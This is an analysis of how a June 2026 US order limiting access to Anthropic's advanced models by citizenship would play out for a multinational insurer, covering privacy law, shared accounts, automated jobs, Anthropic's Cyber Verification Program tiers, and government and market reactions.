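A company's login system usually records a person's name, email address, department and office, but citizenship is more likely to be in the personnel files. Anthropic, for example, collects job applicants' nationality, country of birth and visa details to check whether they are allowed to work, and cites a legal obligation as its reason for processing this data.

An employer in London could not justify a citizenship check at login as a legal obligation, because British and EU privacy law require the obligation to come from domestic or EU law, not an American order. The employer would have to argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the employee's, and tell staff about the new use of their data. India's 2023 data protection act is more permissive, because it lets employers use staff data without consent to protect themselves from loss or liability. Ontario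 has no general privacy law for private-sector employees, but its human rights code forbids discrimination by citizenship at work. No regulator in these places appears to have ruled on a citizenship check for an AI model.

An order as broad as Lutnick's would mostly avoid this problem. The insurer would cut off its foreign offices, so it would need immigration status only for its staff in the United States. Its export office could check their documents and send the login system only a yes or no for each person, not their citizenship. An order limited to certain nationalities would force the insurer to ask staff in London and Toronto about their nationality as well.

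The developer's own checks would not fill the gap. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals may show a passport or a driver's license, and a license often doesn't reveal citizenship. A business gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the person who verifies on its behalf shows an ID, but its other employees do not have to.

Anthropic probably did not change its privacy policy to comply with the order, although the law firm HSF Kramer presumed so, writing that Anthropic made the change during the ban so that it could collect citizenship data. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* reports that Anthropic published the policy on June 8, four days before the letter, and that the changes applied only to consumer accounts.

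### Shared accounts, contractors and resellers

If five claims reviewers share one login, the insurer cannot admit the American and exclude the Canadian. The same is true of an API key, a password that software uses to call a model, because anyone who has a copy can use it. The insurer would have to give each user and each program a separate identity before it could apply any rule about people.

An engineer from the outsourcing firm may be able to reach the model through the insurer's account or one that her employer pays for. If only the insurer blocks her, she can still paste the insurer's claims into the model through her employer's account. The insurer therefore needs to control its own logins and have a contract term that covers contractors' use of other accounts.

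Many companies also buy models through a cloud provider or use them inside another company's software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers to find out whether a provider could keep sending requests to a suspended model through a managed service or secondary platform. It also recommends checking aliases and fallback settings. A program that always calls a developer's "latest" model could start using a restricted one without anyone at the insurer choosing it.

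TCS uses Claude itself and is also building products on it for banks, insurers and governments. One of its British businesses, Diligenta, plans to use Claude in serving more than 22 million life and pension policyholders. If a nationality rule covered everyone who received the model's answers, Diligenta might have to consider the citizenship of those policyholders.

### Software with no user present

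Every night, a program at the insurer sends the day's claims to the model and saves a summary of each. Nobody logs in, so there is no user whose citizenship can be checked. The next morning, an adjuster in Toronto reads the summaries.

As with agents inside an AI company, she is probably not using the model unless she can instruct it, for example by changing the program's prompt. The insurer could name one person responsible for each automated job and record who receives its results. Under an order with criminal penalties, many companies would switch the job to another model.

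Such work may grow quickly. TCS's chairman, N. Chandrasekaran, expects that the company could one day have as many AI agents as employees, roughly half a million, according to The Week's *TCS bets big on Anthropic Claude* (2026). Greenberg Traurig warned that export-control obligations could extend to agents and to any system that sends prompts or code to a controlled model, if foreign staff can reach the model through them.

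### Citizenship, location and approved organization

A government or a developer could decide who gets access to a model based on users' citizenship, their location, or the organization they work for. The table applies each test to the insurer.

| | Citizenship (as in the June 12 order) | Location (US only) | Approved organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Immigration status and location of every user | The real location behind every request | The company's identity and a list of users |
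| Employees shut out, of 10,000 | 4,600 | 4,000 | 4,000 if the approval covers only the Chicago parent; none if it covers every subsidiary |
| Contractors shut out, of 500 | 500 | 400 | 500, unless the approval covers them |
| Whom it misses | A dishonest American in Chicago | Anyone dishonest in Chicago, or abroad and connecting through a US server | A dishonest employee of an approved company |
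| Tried for AI models? | Ordered in June 2026, but Anthropic closed the models to everyone | Yes, though to exclude particular places | Yes |

The June order was based on both citizenship and location. A rule based only on foreign-person status would admit the 50 Americans abroad and exclude 4,550 employees.

Developers already limit access by location. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* require customers and their users to follow its policy on supported countries and regions. According to FStech's *Goldman Sachs ‘stops bankers’ accessing Anthropic’s Claude models in Hong Kong*, Goldman Sachs consulted Anthropic, interpreted its contract strictly, and removed Claude for its bankers in Hong Kong, who had used it through the bank's internal AI platform. When requests come from a customer's own servers, the developer may not know where the user is, so the customer has to enforce the limit.

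A firm can also easily get around location-based restrictions by setting up a company elsewhere. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Like BIS's newest chip controls, this rule requires checking a company's owners but not its employees.

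### Applying for Mythos 5.2

The approved-organization test now has detailed rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security teams apply to use Mythos 5.2 and other models with fewer safeguards. Life scientists have a separate program.

| Level | Typical work | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
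| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on an organization's own systems | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An administrator applies once for the whole organization, but Anthropic treats each account as a separate organization. If the insurer's London subsidiary has its own account, it has to apply separately. The administrator then assigns access to particular groups of users. Those groups could include an Indian analyst in Chicago, because the published requirements include no citizenship test.

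Outside testers have to apply through their own firm. An approved company needs further approval to use the model for clients' security work, and clients still may not prompt it directly. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* program is stricter about third parties. Customers may not extend their access to outside users or build it into products for their own customers.

Anthropic also restricts the use of API keys by automated programs. At the lowest level, programs may use keys only if the keys expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026, they may not use keys at all. The upper two levels already require customers to turn keys off. Anthropic recommends a system that lets programs prove their identity without a permanent key. The customer then knows which program is calling the model, but not who will read the answer.

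User limits keep these programs small compared with an ordinary deployment. A company like TCS could give Red Team Access to at most 75 people, or 0.15 percent of the 50,000 it is equipping with Claude. Account administrators count toward the limit, and if the company exceeds it, all of its groups lose access until the company is back within the limit.

More employees can benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. In August, Anthropic began using the model in Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that users never prompt the model themselves, so they cannot ask it to write an attack. The insurer's programmers in Toronto could fix their software this way without anyone deciding whether they were entitled to use Mythos.

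### Can foreign companies qualify?

Foreign companies qualified for access before the June order. On June 2, Anthropic expanded access to the first Mythos model to 150 more organizations in 15 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). India was among those countries, according to Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026). Lutnick's June 26 list named only US institutions.

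Today a company abroad can apply for the Cyber Verification Program, and its administrator can use an identity document from most countries. But Anthropic considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could divert the technology or a government could compel access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It does not say which countries fail this review.

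The US government helps review every applicant for Specialized Access. For current models, members of Project Glasswing move to that level without a new review. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organizations eligible in the US and abroad, but it does not appear to have published how many foreign companies have been approved or refused.

A foreign subsidiary of an American company is therefore probably better off than it was in June, because its location no longer excludes it automatically. Its access still depends on how Anthropic, a private company, judges its country, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw that access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

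### Advice to customers

Greenberg Traurig told companies to list every program that could call a restricted model and find out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could reach it. It also told them to keep records of when they cut off access and which model they used instead. The insurer could do most of this before any order arrived, and the list would also help in an ordinary outage.

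HSF Kramer recommended reviewing supplier contracts and planning for the sudden loss of an essential model. It also thought negotiating with the government might work better than suing. Anthropic negotiated, and the controls ended in 18 days, but a customer has much less to offer the government than the model's developer. The Israeli firm Barnea Jaffa Lande warned that the order could extend US export rules to Israeli companies that use American models or build them into their operations.

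A backup model from another American company would protect the insurer from an order against one developer, but not from a rule that applied to every model above some level of ability. An open-weight model, which the insurer could download and run itself, would protect against both because no supplier could then switch it off.

Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, but relying on those models carries its own political risk. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Sam Bresnick of CSET as saying there was already talk in China of keeping foreigners from its most advanced models. If that happened, a customer could keep the version it had downloaded but might not get the next one.

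### What governments and buyers did

Foreign politicians reacted within days. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Bracy reports both statements in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

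The shutdown gave supporters of official plans for home-grown AI a vivid example, but it did not cause those plans, which came before the order. The European Commission proposed its package on chips, cloud services and AI earlier in June, and Canada released a national AI strategy with similar aims in the week of the order. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that allied governments would remember how easily the United States could cut them off. It may take years to see from their budgets and contracts whether she is right.

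Rival developers used the order in their marketing. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and promoted it as open to users in any country. Japan's Sakana advertised a model as free of "the risk of export controls". In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call these releases responses to the American policy. That may be true of the advertising and perhaps the timing, but training an advanced model takes much longer than a day.

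There is less evidence about what customers bought. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that change must have happened before June 12, since their essay appeared on July 1. OpenRouter's users can also choose a different model for each request, so they are a poor guide to large companies with annual contracts.

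Five Democratic senators warned in August that unpredictable American policy would push customers toward Chinese models. Bresnick agreed that the unpredictability made the problem worse, but thought price and the freedom to adapt the models mattered more. DoorDash's managers, for example, said they planned to keep sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. Splitting work this way saves money, so a company would have a reason to do it even without an export order.

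No published figures appear to show how many customers left American developers because of the June order.

### The case for acting at short notice

Supporters of the order can accept most of these costs and still defend it. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents an export lawyer's argument that if officials believe a jailbreak gives foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. A hospital or a power company may not recover from an attack as easily as a customer can recover from two weeks without a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, concede that a model like Mythos could give a hostile group real advantages if its safeguards failed.

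Customers may also lose little, because most work can move to an older model. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 available throughout the ban, and some Glasswing members could still use the earlier Mythos Preview, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Even when every model is available, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends starting with the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday work.

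If a tenth of the 4,600 employees the insurer shuts out need the newest model, and each does a quarter less useful work without it, the insurer would lose about six staff-years over 18 days, or just over 1 percent of its output in that period. Both the tenth and the quarter are guesses. The loss would be much larger for a company whose product depends on the model, as Legion LegalTech told the court in its suit.

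Some tasks are easier than others to move from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5. In Anthropic's published comparison, Opus 5.5 scores 45.5 percent on a difficult coding test, against 49.1 percent for Fable 5.2, but only 21.3 percent against 41.3 percent on a test of freelance projects. An insurer summarizing claims would barely notice the change, but one that had handed whole projects to Fable 5.2 might have to give them back to people.

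The argument supports briefly limiting a dangerous ability better than it supports excluding people by nationality. It also depends on the older models staying available. Without its safeguards, Opus 5.5 scores higher than the restricted Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's two hacking tests. A government that restricted models with the abilities of Mythos 5.1 could therefore cut off the model customers were meant to fall back on.
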